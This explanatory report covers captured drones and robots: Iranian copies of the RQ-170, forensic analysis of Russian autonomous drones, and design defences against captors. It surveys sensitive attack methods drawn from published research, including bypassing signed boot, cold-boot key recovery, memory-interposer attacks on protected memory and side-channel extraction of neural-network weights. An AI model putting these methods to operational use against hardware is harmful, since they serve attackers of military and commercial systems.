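Iran said in April 2012 that it was building a replica of the RQ-170. Two years later it displayed what it called a working copy, which industry sources dismissed as a cheap mock-up, according to USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake*. In November 2014 state television showed a copy in flight, supposedly 60 per cent of full size. An aerospace engineer who knew the original told The National Interest that it looked more like a one-fifth scale model. It rocked from side to side at a rate typical of a small aircraft, and a civilian helicopter could keep up with it. A one-fifth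 scale model would have a wingspan of about 12 feet, compared with roughly 40 feet for a 60 per cent copy.

By October 2016 Iran had two designs based on the captured drone. Nadimi (2016), in *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs*, describes a scale model of one, the Saegheh, with four guided weapons under it, and a video that supposedly showed a full-size version, the Simorgh (also called the Shahed 171), taking off. Nadimi thought Iran might be getting close to matching the original's aerodynamics but still be years from matching its internal systems and electronics. Weapons hung on the outside would also spoil the drone's stealth, because they reflect radar. Janes calls the Simorgh a copy and the Saegheh a simplified version.

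At least one of these aircraft flew a real mission. On 10 February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had taken off near Palmyra in Syria and entered Israeli airspace. An Israeli air force general identified it as a Shahed 171 and said that Iran had "more or less duplicated" the RQ-170. Defense News (2018) reported that Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, was less sure of the model. The Shahed 171 is supposed to have a jet engine, but Inbar could see no hot exhaust in the Israeli video. The drone could instead have been a Saegheh, which has a piston engine and a propeller.

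Israeli officers said that they had followed the drone since take-off. This is evidence against its stealth, but it is not conclusive, because a stealth aircraft is easier to track when the enemy knows where and when it takes off. The outer shape is close to the original and at least one version flies, but there is no good public evidence that Iran reproduced the coatings, sensors or radar signature. Shape is also the easiest part to copy without capturing an aircraft, because an engineer can get much of the outline from photographs. *How Iran's American-style drones compare to US models* (Tollast, 2025) lists several Iranian drones that look American, including one almost identical to the Reaper.

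Simpler drones have been quicker to copy. In December 2012, Iran claimed to have captured an American ScanEagle, a small propeller-driven surveillance drone, and about ten months later it unveiled a copy called the Yasir. Nadimi reports that the Yasir had been flying in Syria in support of the Assad government since 2013. He notes that several countries in the region use ScanEagles, so the one Iran displayed may not have come from American forces.

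The United States has since copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, a cheap, triangular loitering munition that Russia has used heavily in Ukraine. The American LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), made by the Arizona company SpektreWorks, has nearly the same outline and costs about $35,000, according to NDTV. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called it an original Iranian design and said, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America". His remark confirms that LUCAS started from a captured Shahed, but not how much of the inside is the same, since American engineers may have replaced what they pulled out. The Shahed-136 has little in common with the RQ-170, a stealth jet, so the link NDTV draws from the RQ-170's capture to LUCAS seems weak.

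In January 2026 UNITED24 Media's *How Reverse-Engineered Russian Drones Ended Up Flying for Ukraine* reported a similar case on a smaller scale. Ukrainian soldiers gave volunteers a captured Russian drone that trails a thin optical fibre, so radio jammers cannot cut its link. The Czech company SPARK studied the drone and used it as the basis for its own, which it now supplies to Ukraine. Much of the value of both these drones lies in a cheap arrangement of parts that an engineer can see after opening the case. The RQ-170's value lay more in materials and electronics, and it is much harder to work out how to make those from a finished example.

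### Putting the same machine back in the air

Reusing a captured drone takes less skill than copying it. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its camera. Jamming often brings these drones down without destroying them. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* reports that Russian troops have been reprogramming Ukrainian FPV drones and flying them again. They connect the drone to a computer by USB and load clean control software. Many FPV drones use hobby electronics and freely available software, so a workshop can do this without knowing how the original owner set the drone up.

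The captor still has to supply a pilot, because an FPV drone doesn't choose its own targets. A drone with onboard targeting could choose targets for its captor, who might only have to change which vehicles it ranked highest. There is little evidence of how hard this would be, because the best-documented seizures have involved machines with much less onboard autonomy. The difficulty would depend partly on whether the captor could read and alter the software.

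### Reports of booby-trapped software

In spring 2025 several outlets reported that Ukraine had begun to put malware in its drones to punish anyone who reused them. According to the reports, some drones burned out the USB port of a computer connected to them, and others blocked attempts to load new software. The most elaborate kind reportedly appeared to work normally after reprogramming, then let Ukraine take back control or find the Russian pilot.

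Very little independent evidence supports these reports. Euromaidan Press summarises a Forbes article by Vikram Mittal, and the only evidence it mentions is a video on social media and the Reddit post that shared it. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* covers the same video and says it seems to come from Russian sources. dev.ua traces similar claims to the Telegram channel of a Russian project that trains drone operators, and to X users who follow such channels. The public can therefore be fairly confident that some Russians complained about infected drones. But Ukraine doesn't appear to have confirmed infecting drones, and nobody seems to have published an analysis of an infected one.

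Of the three effects, blocking new software is the most plausible, because many chips have a setting that does it, and a technician might well call that a virus. Software alone is unlikely to burn out a USB port, but extra circuitry in the drone could send a damaging voltage through the cable. Hidden code that retakes control of the drone is the least plausible, because it would have to survive the reprogramming and still have a working radio connection to someone in Ukraine. To report where the pilot was, the drone would also need a way to determine its own position, and many FPV drones have no satellite receiver.

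Even an unconfirmed story can slow a captor down. The Russian project advised operators to disable the other ports on their computers and check each drone with special software before reusing it. A workshop that follows this advice will take longer to return every captured drone to service, including those with nothing wrong with them.

### Deceiving a drone that still follows its orders

A captor can also control a drone's sensor readings without changing its software. The drone keeps following its owner's instructions, but its actions serve the captor. This happened to the Texas helicopter when it tried to hold its hover, and may have happened to the RQ-170 on the way to Kashmar. Comparing hashes wouldn't detect the attack because the software is unchanged, and signed commands wouldn't prevent it because the captor doesn't send any commands.

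Cameras can be deceived as well. Armies have long built dummy tanks to draw enemy fire, and a convincing dummy of a high-value vehicle might lure a drone that picks its own targets to a place where soldiers are waiting to collect it. But deception only works while the captor controls enough of what the drone senses. An inertial system or a view of a familiar river could expose a false satellite position, if the designer had specified which source the drone should use when they disagree. The public evidence for deceiving a drone over a long flight is much weaker than the evidence for reprogramming one, since it rests mainly on the disputed Iranian account.

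A captor who returns a machine may be trying to deceive its owner, having added a tracking device or altered the software. The Chinese navy had the glider for four days and the Iranian navy had two of the Saildrones overnight, long enough in both cases to make such changes. An operator therefore has to inspect a returned machine before it rejoins the fleet.

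## What a captor can read from the hardware

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia makes in large numbers. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station. Ukrainian officials say no pilot was steering it and its software would have picked the exact target. Some of the other drones that Russia tested on the city didn't explode, so Ukrainian investigators could take apart nearly whole aircraft as well as wreckage.

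### The files on the Molniya

Investigators found that the drones carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and smart cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, and officials could open the terrain images that the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course. They also examined code that they said showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack, such as propane tanks. The computers in the intact test drones were also unencrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

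Jetson computers can encrypt their storage and refuse unsigned software, but the product's builder has to switch these features on. Nobody outside Russia knows why the Molniya's builders left the encryption off. They may have been in a hurry or expected the explosion to destroy the computer.

Some of the evidence that the drones chose their own targets is much stronger than the rest. The make of the computer is well established, because reporters photographed the modules from two drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Kramer writes that Ukrainian commanders first suspected the drones were autonomous because of the computers and missing antennas, and that further investigation confirmed it.

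A missing antenna doesn't prove much by itself. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone can fly to programmed coordinates without an antenna, though it wouldn't need a Jetson for that. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told Kramer that the Jetson "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. But a drone might carry a Jetson only to match its camera view to stored terrain images, so the code is the most important evidence.

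The code is better evidence of what the computer could do than of what it was doing, though DroneXL goes further and treats it as proof of the latter. Many vision models start from a free one that recognises 80 everyday things, including giraffes and toothbrushes, so a drone's software may contain labels for objects that the drone never looks for. Propane tanks aren't among those 80, so if the officials read the code correctly, somebody probably trained the model to recognise them on purpose. An investigator would need a log of the software's decisions to find out what it did on a particular flight, and the officials haven't mentioned one.

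The flight of 6 July is especially hard to reconstruct because the drone hit a building before it reached the petrol station. According to Kramer, its target was "most likely" propane tanks. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that the modules appeared to have learned to recognise several types of target, including petrol stations. A drone that recognises the station its operators sent it to makes a much smaller choice than one that picks out a tank there.

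Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) draw on that article, so they don't confirm it independently. One side in the war holds the files, and no outside specialist seems to have published an analysis of them. The public can be fairly confident that Russia was flying Molniyas with software for recognising and attacking certain objects, but less confident about what this drone would have hit.

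### The V2U, a year earlier

Ukraine had already taken apart the V2U, another Russian drone with a Jetson Orin, but published less about its software. The V2U is a loitering munition with a 1.2-metre wingspan, and it can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour. Its first known use in combat was in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). That June, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of its parts and suppliers. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025).

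Investigators inferred much of the rest from the parts. The agency found only one GPS module and thought this likely meant that the Russians had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that the drone "presumably" compared its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. The word "presumably" suggests that investigators had not found such photographs on the V2U, although they did find them on the Molniya. But they may not have published everything they found.

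The V2U also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which gave it a two-way data link. It could therefore have chosen targets by itself on some flights and received commands on others. DroneXL reports that on some V2U flights a person picked the objective and the software handled only the last stage of the attack.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, said that at least three later V2Us had no modem and concluded that the model was now fully autonomous, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. But in February 2026 he photographed a V2U's modem, which can pass data and commands between drones, as Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports. A teardown therefore shows how one aircraft was equipped, and later ones may be equipped differently.

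CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, based on the V2U's missing communication parts, its onboard computer and its behaviour, which included flying under jamming and using visual markings to coordinate in groups. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on observations from the ground as well as the hardware. With the Molniya, investigators could look for evidence of autonomy in the files.

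### What the contents are worth

Terrain images stored on a drone show where it could go. If they cover only a narrow strip, the strip traces the route, and one end lies near the launch point. A larger map reveals less about both. The trade site iHLS reports that each V2U drone carries its map on a 100-gigabyte drive. At half a metre and three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed image takes up 12 megabytes per square kilometre, so the drive could hold about 8,300 square kilometres. That's a square about 90 kilometres on each side, far more than a drone with a range of 60 kilometres needs for one flight.

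A flight log can reveal more, because many autopilots record the take-off position so that the drone can return to it. A captor who reads the log within hours may find the crew still there. This is valuable in Ukraine, where, as Kramer notes, drone pilots have become prime targets. Crews move, so one old launch point may be useless, but logs from dozens of drones can show which roads and fields the crews prefer. They can also show where the drones lost satellite navigation, and the captor can use this to judge how well its own jammers work.

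Stolen keys let the captor pose as the drone until the operator revokes them. The control code remains useful for longer, because the whole fleet may run it for months. It helps the captor plan how to catch the next drone, because it contains the rules for ranking targets, any programming mistakes and the procedure the drone follows when it loses its link.

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training, and they determine what it recognises. With a copy of them and a Jetson, which Tom's Hardware prices from $249, a captor can run thousands of pictures through the model and see which ones it misidentifies. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware doesn't report whether they first tested the sheets on a captured model, but a captor with the files could run that test.

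A captor can also learn from the parts themselves, which encryption can't hide. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and found that American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors. According to DroneXL, Ukrainian intelligence dated the Jetson in a Russian S-71M cruise missile to March 2025. Investigators can use such dates and serial numbers to trace suppliers and estimate how quickly a factory turns parts into weapons.

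### Encrypted storage

Encryption prevents a captor from reading the files by moving a memory card or storage chip to another computer. Modern processors can encrypt and decrypt data fast enough that a drone hardly slows down. Encryption would probably have kept the Ukrainian investigators from simply opening the Molniya's terrain images, provided that the drone's builders had stored the key safely.

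The worst place to keep the encryption key is in an ordinary file on the same drone, because anyone who copies the storage gets the key along with the data. It is safer inside the processor or a separate security chip, which can use the key to decrypt data but has no command for revealing it. The captor then has to attack that chip or make the drone decrypt the files itself.

The operator can also load the key just before take-off and keep it only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A captor who finds this drone with a flat battery gets encrypted files and no key. But if the computer restarts in mid-air, it loses the key too and can't open its own map. The key also may not vanish at once, because ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds after losing power, and for minutes if chilled, as a team led from Princeton University showed in 2008.

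Encryption does not protect data that the drone has already decrypted. If the drone decrypts its files automatically when it powers on, the captor may only need to charge the battery and find a way to read the decrypted data while the computer is running.

### Software that must carry a signature

A captor who can load new software onto a drone can use it to copy out the drone's decrypted files. Signed boot is meant to prevent this. When the computer starts, a small program permanently built into the processor checks the signature on the next piece of software, using a public key whose hash is also fixed in the chip. That software checks the piece after it, and so on up to the flight program. If someone has changed any of this software, the computer will not run it.

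Signed boot would stop a workshop from reloading a drone's software, as Russian troops do with captured FPV drones, unless the workshop also replaced the computer. It would also stop a captor from adding hidden software before handing a drone back. A captor can still read signed files, so designers combine signed boot with encryption and set the security chip to release the storage key only after the signature checks pass.

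The weak point is the first program in the chain, which is permanently built into the chip. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in that part of Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, which runs the Nintendo Switch games console and an older Jetson computer. Anyone with physical access could use the flaw to run unsigned software, and Nvidia couldn't repair the chips it had already sold. Laboratories can also disturb a chip's power supply at the moment it checks a signature, so that the chip skips the check. A captor may not need either method if an older version of the flight software has a known bug. That version's signature is still valid, so the captor can load it unless the chip keeps track of version numbers and rejects earlier ones.

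### Erasing the keys

A tamper response destroys secret keys before the captor can reach them. Switches under a cover can detect that someone has opened it. A mesh of fine wires around a chip detects drilling when a wire breaks, and other sensors detect light, cold or unusual voltage. When one of them triggers, a circuit erases the keys, a process engineers call zeroization.

Erasing the keys is much faster than erasing the data. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so a drone can wipe it in far less than a second, which makes a hundred gigabytes of encrypted maps unreadable. Overwriting the maps could take many minutes and might miss some of the data, because flash storage spreads writes across different cells to reduce wear and can leave old copies behind.

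FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, sets four levels of protection, and accredited laboratories test products against it. The levels also cover software and authentication, but the physical requirements show most clearly what a captor would have to overcome.

| FIPS 140-3 level | Main physical requirement | What it does to a captor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Almost nothing |
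| 2 | Seals or coatings that show damage | Leaves a mark the owner can find later |
| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover or door | Forces the captor to get in some other way |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that trigger erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Leaves no unguarded side |

Level 2 helps only if the owner gets the drone back. The other levels apply only to the cryptographic module, which may be a single chip. A manufacturer could put a Level 4 chip in a drone and still store the maps unencrypted on a memory card. Even if the maps are encrypted, the main computer has to hold them in readable form outside the protected chip during the flight.

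Tamper sensors need power. If they run only on the flight battery, a captor can disconnect it and then open the case without triggering them. A small backup battery prevents this until it runs out. Some designs also keep the cryptographic key in memory that needs constant power, so the key is erased when the backup battery dies. This protects the key from a laboratory that waits for the battery to run out, but it also locks out an owner who finds the drone a year later.

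A captor can sometimes extract a drone's secrets without triggering the erasure of its keys, for example by measuring the chip's power use from outside the tamper sensors, or by switching on the drone and letting it decrypt its own files. A shark bite or a hard landing can trigger the erasure by accident, and the drone would then lose the keys it needs to fly home. The consequences are greater with nuclear weapon locks, which can disable the weapon as well as protect a secret.

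### Keys that come from the chip itself

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that avoids storing the key. Chips of the same design differ slightly in the delays along their wires and the voltages at which their transistors switch. A PUF uses these differences to turn one string of bits, called a challenge, into another, called the response, that depends on the particular chip. The manufacturer can't make a second chip that gives the same responses.

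Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar (2026), in *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks*, use a PUF to protect a drone's private key. Before the drone enters service, it measures its response to a challenge *Ch* and computes two things from it, a secret *s* and some helper data *w*:

(*s*, *w*) = Gen(PUF(*Ch*))

The drone encrypts its private key with *s* and then erases *s*. It keeps the encrypted key, the challenge and the helper data. When it needs the private key again, it measures the chip once more and recovers the secret:

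*s* = Rep(PUF(*Ch*), *w*)

The helper data is necessary because heat and electrical noise change a few bits of the response each time. Suppose the chip's response is 01101 and the secret is a single 1, which the drone writes five times as 11111. The two strings differ in the first and fourth places, so the drone stores 10010 as its helper data. Next time the chip gives 01001, with one bit wrong. The drone uses the helper data to flip the first and fourth bits, which gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so it still recovers the secret as 1. Real designs work on the same principle, with better error-correcting codes and far more bits.

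Someone who copies the drone's whole memory to a laptop gets the encrypted key, the challenge and the helper data, but can't decrypt the key without the chip. The method also needs little storage or time. Yadav and colleagues put the permanent storage it uses on the drone at 1,972 bytes and the time to recover *s* at 3.85 milliseconds. They took that time from earlier work and didn't test the scheme on a drone.

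But a captor who has the drone also has the chip. Yadav and colleagues admit that the captor can read the challenge and the helper data from memory, run the PUF on the genuine hardware and "fully recover" the secret. The captor therefore has no need to cut into the PUF and probe it, which they argue would destroy the tiny differences it depends on.

They reply that the damage stops at the captured drone. Its secret reveals nothing about any other drone's secret, because every chip is different, and the operator can bar the drone from the network after discovering the capture. Both points are sound, but *s* is an ordinary string of bits, so a captor who recovers it can decrypt the private key and copy that key to another computer. Logging in to the ground station under this scheme also takes a fresh PUF response, so the captor would have to keep the chip working to do that.

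The paper also includes a formal check with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on communication protocols. The check found that *s* stays secret however many times the drone logs in, but it assumes that the attacker cannot run the PUF. That assumption is reasonable for someone listening to the radio traffic but not for someone holding the drone, so the result doesn't contradict the admission.

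At each login the drone scrambles the challenge before giving it to the PUF, so that eavesdroppers can't collect matching challenges and responses. With enough pairs, an attacker could train a model to predict the chip's responses and would no longer need the chip. But the paper doesn't explain how the drone recovers the same *s* after scrambling, since a good PUF gives an unrelated response to a different challenge and the helper data works only with the original response. A captor can also bypass the scrambling by feeding challenges straight into the chip, and can record as many pairs as they like.

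A physical unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip but not the person holding it. A phone's owner can add a PIN, but a drone that works alone has nobody to enter one. Signed boot makes this weakness harder to exploit by keeping the captor's own software off the computer. A tamper response can also erase the helper data, which even the genuine chip needs to recover the secret.

### Protected memory on servers

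Some server processors also encrypt working memory and block even the computer's own operating system from accessing parts of it. Cloud companies use these features, which include Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, to assure customers that nobody at the data centre can read their data. A drone needs the same protection against whoever captures it, and these features are the closest commercial equivalent. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that defeated them.

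The attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all use a small circuit board placed between the memory and the rest of the computer. The attacker needs physical access to install the board and control of the operating system to use it.

For Battering RAM, a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built a board for about $50 that let them read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect. On AMD machines, they defeated the check that tells a customer whether a virtual machine started with the right software. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost less than $1,000 and extracted the secret key that an Intel server uses to prove that its protection is genuine, so an attacker could forge that proof. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from the same two American universities and the company Synkhronix, also cost less than $1,000 and extracted such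 keys from newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory.

All three attacks work because the processors, to save time, encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way every time. An attacker watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values, and can put back an old encrypted value without the processor detecting it. Intel and AMD responded that these features were never meant to withstand physical tampering with the memory.

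The attacks were built for memory that plugs into a slot, so these boards wouldn't fit a Jetson Orin, whose memory chips are soldered to the module. Nobody has shown the same result on a drone. But a captor has the physical access and time that such attacks require, and the makers of the best-known protected memory don't promise to protect against that kind of attacker.

### Copying the neural network

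With storage like the Molniya's, a captor can simply copy the neural network as a file. If the file is encrypted and the key is well protected, the captor can still run the drone and measure the weak electromagnetic signals its processor gives off. These signals vary with the numbers being processed, and researchers have used them to reconstruct neural networks from small commercial chips.

In 2024 a team at North Carolina State University recovered the design of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip used in cameras and other small devices. Their method, TPUXtract, identified details such as the type and size of each layer with a reported accuracy of 99.91 per cent. They needed a working device, a probe close to the chip and laboratory equipment to record the signals. A captor who recovered the design would still have to find the network's weights or train new ones.

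BarraCUDA, published in 2025, showed that signals from a graphics processor reveal the weights of real image-recognition networks. It tested Nvidia's Jetson computers, the family that Ukrainian investigators found in the Russian drones. The attacker has to hold a probe over the running chip and record its signals many times while it processes inputs the attacker knows. A state laboratory could do this, but a workshop near the front probably couldn't, and it would have little reason to try while drones arrive with their files unencrypted.

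A captor can also imitate the network without measuring the chip. If the captor can get the drone's software to accept pictures and output what it recognises in them, they can run many pictures through it and train a new network on the outputs. The copy will make some different mistakes, so it may be a poor guide to what would fool the original, but it could still be accurate enough to show which objects the drone attacks.

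## Designing a unit to carry fewer secrets

A designer who expects that someone will eventually open the hardware can limit the damage by storing less information in it. Computer scientists worked on a very similar problem in software in the 1990s.

### Programs on hostile computers

A mobile agent is a program that moves from one computer to another to do a job for its owner. It might visit several airlines' computers, collect fares and come back with the cheapest. Each computer it visits, called its host, runs the agent, so a dishonest host can read the agent's memory, alter the fares it has collected or give it false answers. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, wrote that ordinary software agents on a malicious server "have no hopes of keeping cryptographic keys secret".

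A probe in its captor's laboratory is in much the same position, but it has two advantages. Any host can copy a program, whereas the probe's chip may resist opening, with help from a tamper response or an unclonable function. The probe has also usually worked undisturbed for hours or months before capture, and it can use that time to put some of its secrets out of the captor's reach.

In *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States*, Hohl (2000) reviewed the two software-only defences that tried to stop every major attack, and judged that neither was ready. In one, the owner encrypts the function the agent computes. The host runs the encrypted function and gets an encrypted answer, which only the owner can decrypt. Two researchers in Berkeley had worked out how to do this for polynomials. Hohl objected that it worked only for a narrow class of functions, that agents couldn't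 give readable results to an untrusted host, and that nobody had implemented it, so its speed was unknown.

Cryptographers have since found slow ways to do any computation on encrypted data. But the objection about readable results is much more serious for a robot. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out that encrypted functions work only when the owner alone learns the answer. A drone's motors can't use an encrypted instruction to turn left, and if the drone carries the key to decrypt it, a captor can look for that key. The same paper proposes a third party that both sides trust a little, but a robot without a communications link can't consult one.

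Hohl proposed the other defence, which was to scramble an agent's code so thoroughly that nobody could understand it before a certain date, after which other computers would refuse to deal with the agent. He admitted that nobody knew whether any scrambling method was good enough or how to calculate a safe date. Hashmi and Brooke (2008), in *Towards Time Limited Secure Agent Execution on Malicious Host*, proposed calculating the protected period from the most computing power an attacker might have, which is hard to estimate for a state laboratory. An expiry date also can't protect secrets that stay useful for years, such as the coordinates of a base.

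Hohl's framework instead detects changes after they have happened. The owner runs the agent again on a trusted computer with the same inputs and compares the results. An operator could check a returned robot this way if the robot had recorded its inputs. The check can't detect a host that falsified those inputs or only read the agent's memory. Reading may leave no trace, so the designer has to guard against it before the robot sets out.

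### Keys that change every hour

Suppose that a survey robot encrypts its measurements with a key that it replaces every hour. To get the new key, it hashes the old one:

*k*(*i* + 1) = *H*(*k*(*i*))

It then erases *k*(*i*). The operator has a copy of the first key, *k*(0), and can calculate all the others from it.

A captor who opens the robot during hour 100 finds *k*(100). Hashing it gives *k*(101), then *k*(102) and so on, so the captor can read whatever the robot records with those keys after the capture. The records from before hour 100 stay secret, because finding *k*(99) would require working out which input gave *k*(100), and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function when the input is a long random key.

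This takes 32 bytes of memory and one hash an hour, so even a very small robot can do it. Erasing the old key is the difficult part. Flash storage can leave old copies behind, so the key should stay in memory that the processor actually overwrites. The operator also has to guard *k*(0), which unlocks the entire log.

The robot can use a second chain of keys to protect its log against forgery. It attaches to each record a short code calculated from the record and the current key. A captor who has only the key for hour 100 can't forge a record from hour 50, but can delete the last 40 hours of records and return the robot as if it had broken down at hour 60. *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack*, by Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, calls defending against this kind of deletion one of the hardest security problems for agents that choose their own route. A robot that can occasionally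 contact its operator can help them detect deletions by reporting how many records it has made.

Protecting future records requires a new secret that the captor doesn't know. Messaging apps get one by exchanging fresh random numbers between phones. A robot working alone can generate random numbers, but it needs some way to store them so that its operator can read them and the captor can't.

### A log that the robot cannot read

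Public-key encryption lets a robot store records that it cannot later decrypt. Anyone who has the operator's public key can encrypt a message with it, but only the operator's private key can decrypt that message. For each record, the robot generates a random key, encrypts the record with it, encrypts the random key with the operator's public key, and then erases the unencrypted random key. It stores the encrypted record and the encrypted key together. A captor who copies the robot's whole memory gets the public key but cannot use it to decrypt the records.

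The extra storage is usually less than 100 bytes per record, or about a kilobyte with newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The newer methods may be worth the space if a laboratory might keep the log for decades. The captor can still encrypt false records with the public key and add them to the log, so the robot also needs the codes that protect against forgery.

The robot can't read its encrypted log either. This doesn't matter if the robot only collects data. The vehicle that followed white sharks off Guadalupe Island steered by the latest reply from the shark's transponder, so it could have encrypted its video while recording. But a robot that navigates by recognising places it has already passed needs to keep some readable record of them. A robot that learns during its mission usually needs to keep old examples too, because a neural network trained only on new ones tends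 to forget what it learned before.

One compromise is to keep only recent records readable and encrypt the rest. If a robot takes one picture a second for eight hours and keeps the last ten minutes readable, its captor can open 600 of 28,800 pictures, or about 2 per cent. The captor may still learn about the other 98 per cent from data the robot derived from them. A map built from those pictures still shows where the robot went, and an attacker can sometimes recover individual training examples from a neural network. The designer therefore has to decide how much detail the map and the network should keep.

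### Instructions that open in the right place

A robot's instructions for later in its mission are harder to protect than its old records, because it will have to read them. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposed that an agent should calculate the key to its instructions from something it finds in its surroundings. The paper's example was an inventor who wants to search a patent database for a "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. Her agent carries a hash of the phrase and compares it with a hash of every five-word sequence in the database. If it finds a match, it uses the phrase to calculate the key to its next instruction, which is to report back. Someone who examines the agent before it finds a match can't read the phrase in it.

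In one version of the method, the agent carries a number *M* and tests each observation *N*:

if *H*(*H*(*N*)) = *M*, then *K* = *H*(*N*)

*K* is the key that decrypts the instructions. The agent hashes the observation twice and compares the result with *M*. If they match, the first hash is *K*. Knowing *M* doesn't directly reveal *K*, because deriving *K* from *M* would require reversing the hash.

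For a robot, *N* could be its position. A drone could carry encrypted instructions for a second site that it can decrypt only on arrival, much as some weapons use sensors to prevent arming until they are in flight. Riordan and Schneier acknowledge that an attacker with both the agent and the right surroundings gets everything. They say this "is often not a problem", but it may be one for a robot, which is often captured close to where it works.

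The captor may not need to visit the site. If the drone's operating area is 1,000 square kilometres and the designer divides it into squares with 10-metre sides, there are 10 million possible positions. The position therefore provides only about 23 bits, since 2²³ is roughly 8.4 million. A laptop that can test a few million positions a second will find the right one in seconds. Hashing makes the key longer but no harder to guess. *Moonshine* (2021) explains that keys generated from random-looking inputs can be no better than those inputs.

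The designer could choose a deliberately slow hash that takes a second to calculate. One computer would then need up to 116 days to try every square, but 1,000 computers would need less than three hours. The drone would also need a second for each test. At 10 metres per second it enters a new square every second, so it would barely keep up, and errors in its position estimate might force it to test the neighbouring squares too.

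A key derived from several observations combined is harder to guess. Riordan and Schneier suggest using the names of several computers inside a company's network. An agent on the network can quickly try every combination of the names it finds there, while an outsider would have to try combinations of names from the whole internet. If a drone's key depends on three positions in our 1,000-square-kilometre area, there are 10²¹ combinations, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

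That calculation assumes the three positions are unrelated. If the captor knows that each one is within a kilometre of the last, the second and third positions each have about 31,000 possibilities, and the same machine finishes in under three hours. The drone must also hash all three positions together. If it carried a separate hash of each, as the agent does in another of Riordan and Schneier's constructions, a captor could find all three with 10 million guesses.

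Riordan and Schneier also designed keys that depend on the date. A server publishes encryption keys for future dates and releases the matching decryption keys when those dates arrive. They suggested putting the server on a satellite, where it would be hard for attackers to reach. A robot would only have to listen for the broadcast, but its captor could do the same, so this method delays decryption by a captor but does not prevent it.

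### Missions stored as hashes

Hashes can also hide a whole list of tasks. Castelló Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues (2019), in *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms*, which *Science Robotics* published in 2021, stored missions for a group of robots in a Merkle tree. This is a branching structure of hashes. At the bottom is one hash for each task, called a leaf, and each hash above combines the two below it, until a single hash, the root, remains at the top. Each leaf combines a hash of something the robot may sense with a hash of what it should do about it:

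leaf = *H*(*H*(sensor reading), *H*(action))

In one mission, wheeled robots about 7 centimetres wide had to carry patches of coloured light to the centre of a 2.5-metre square arena in a set order. A projector cast the patches, and the robots collected them only in software. Each robot stored the tree but not the list of colours. When a robot found a patch, it hashed the colour and the action "carry to target", combined the two and compared the result with the leaf for the current step. If they matched, it delivered the patch, and otherwise it kept searching.

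To prove to the others that the step was complete, the robot then sent them the hashes of the colour and the action, along with the other hashes they needed to calculate the root. If their result matched the root they had stored since the start, they moved on to the next step. For an eight-step mission, this proof is five hashes, or 160 bytes.

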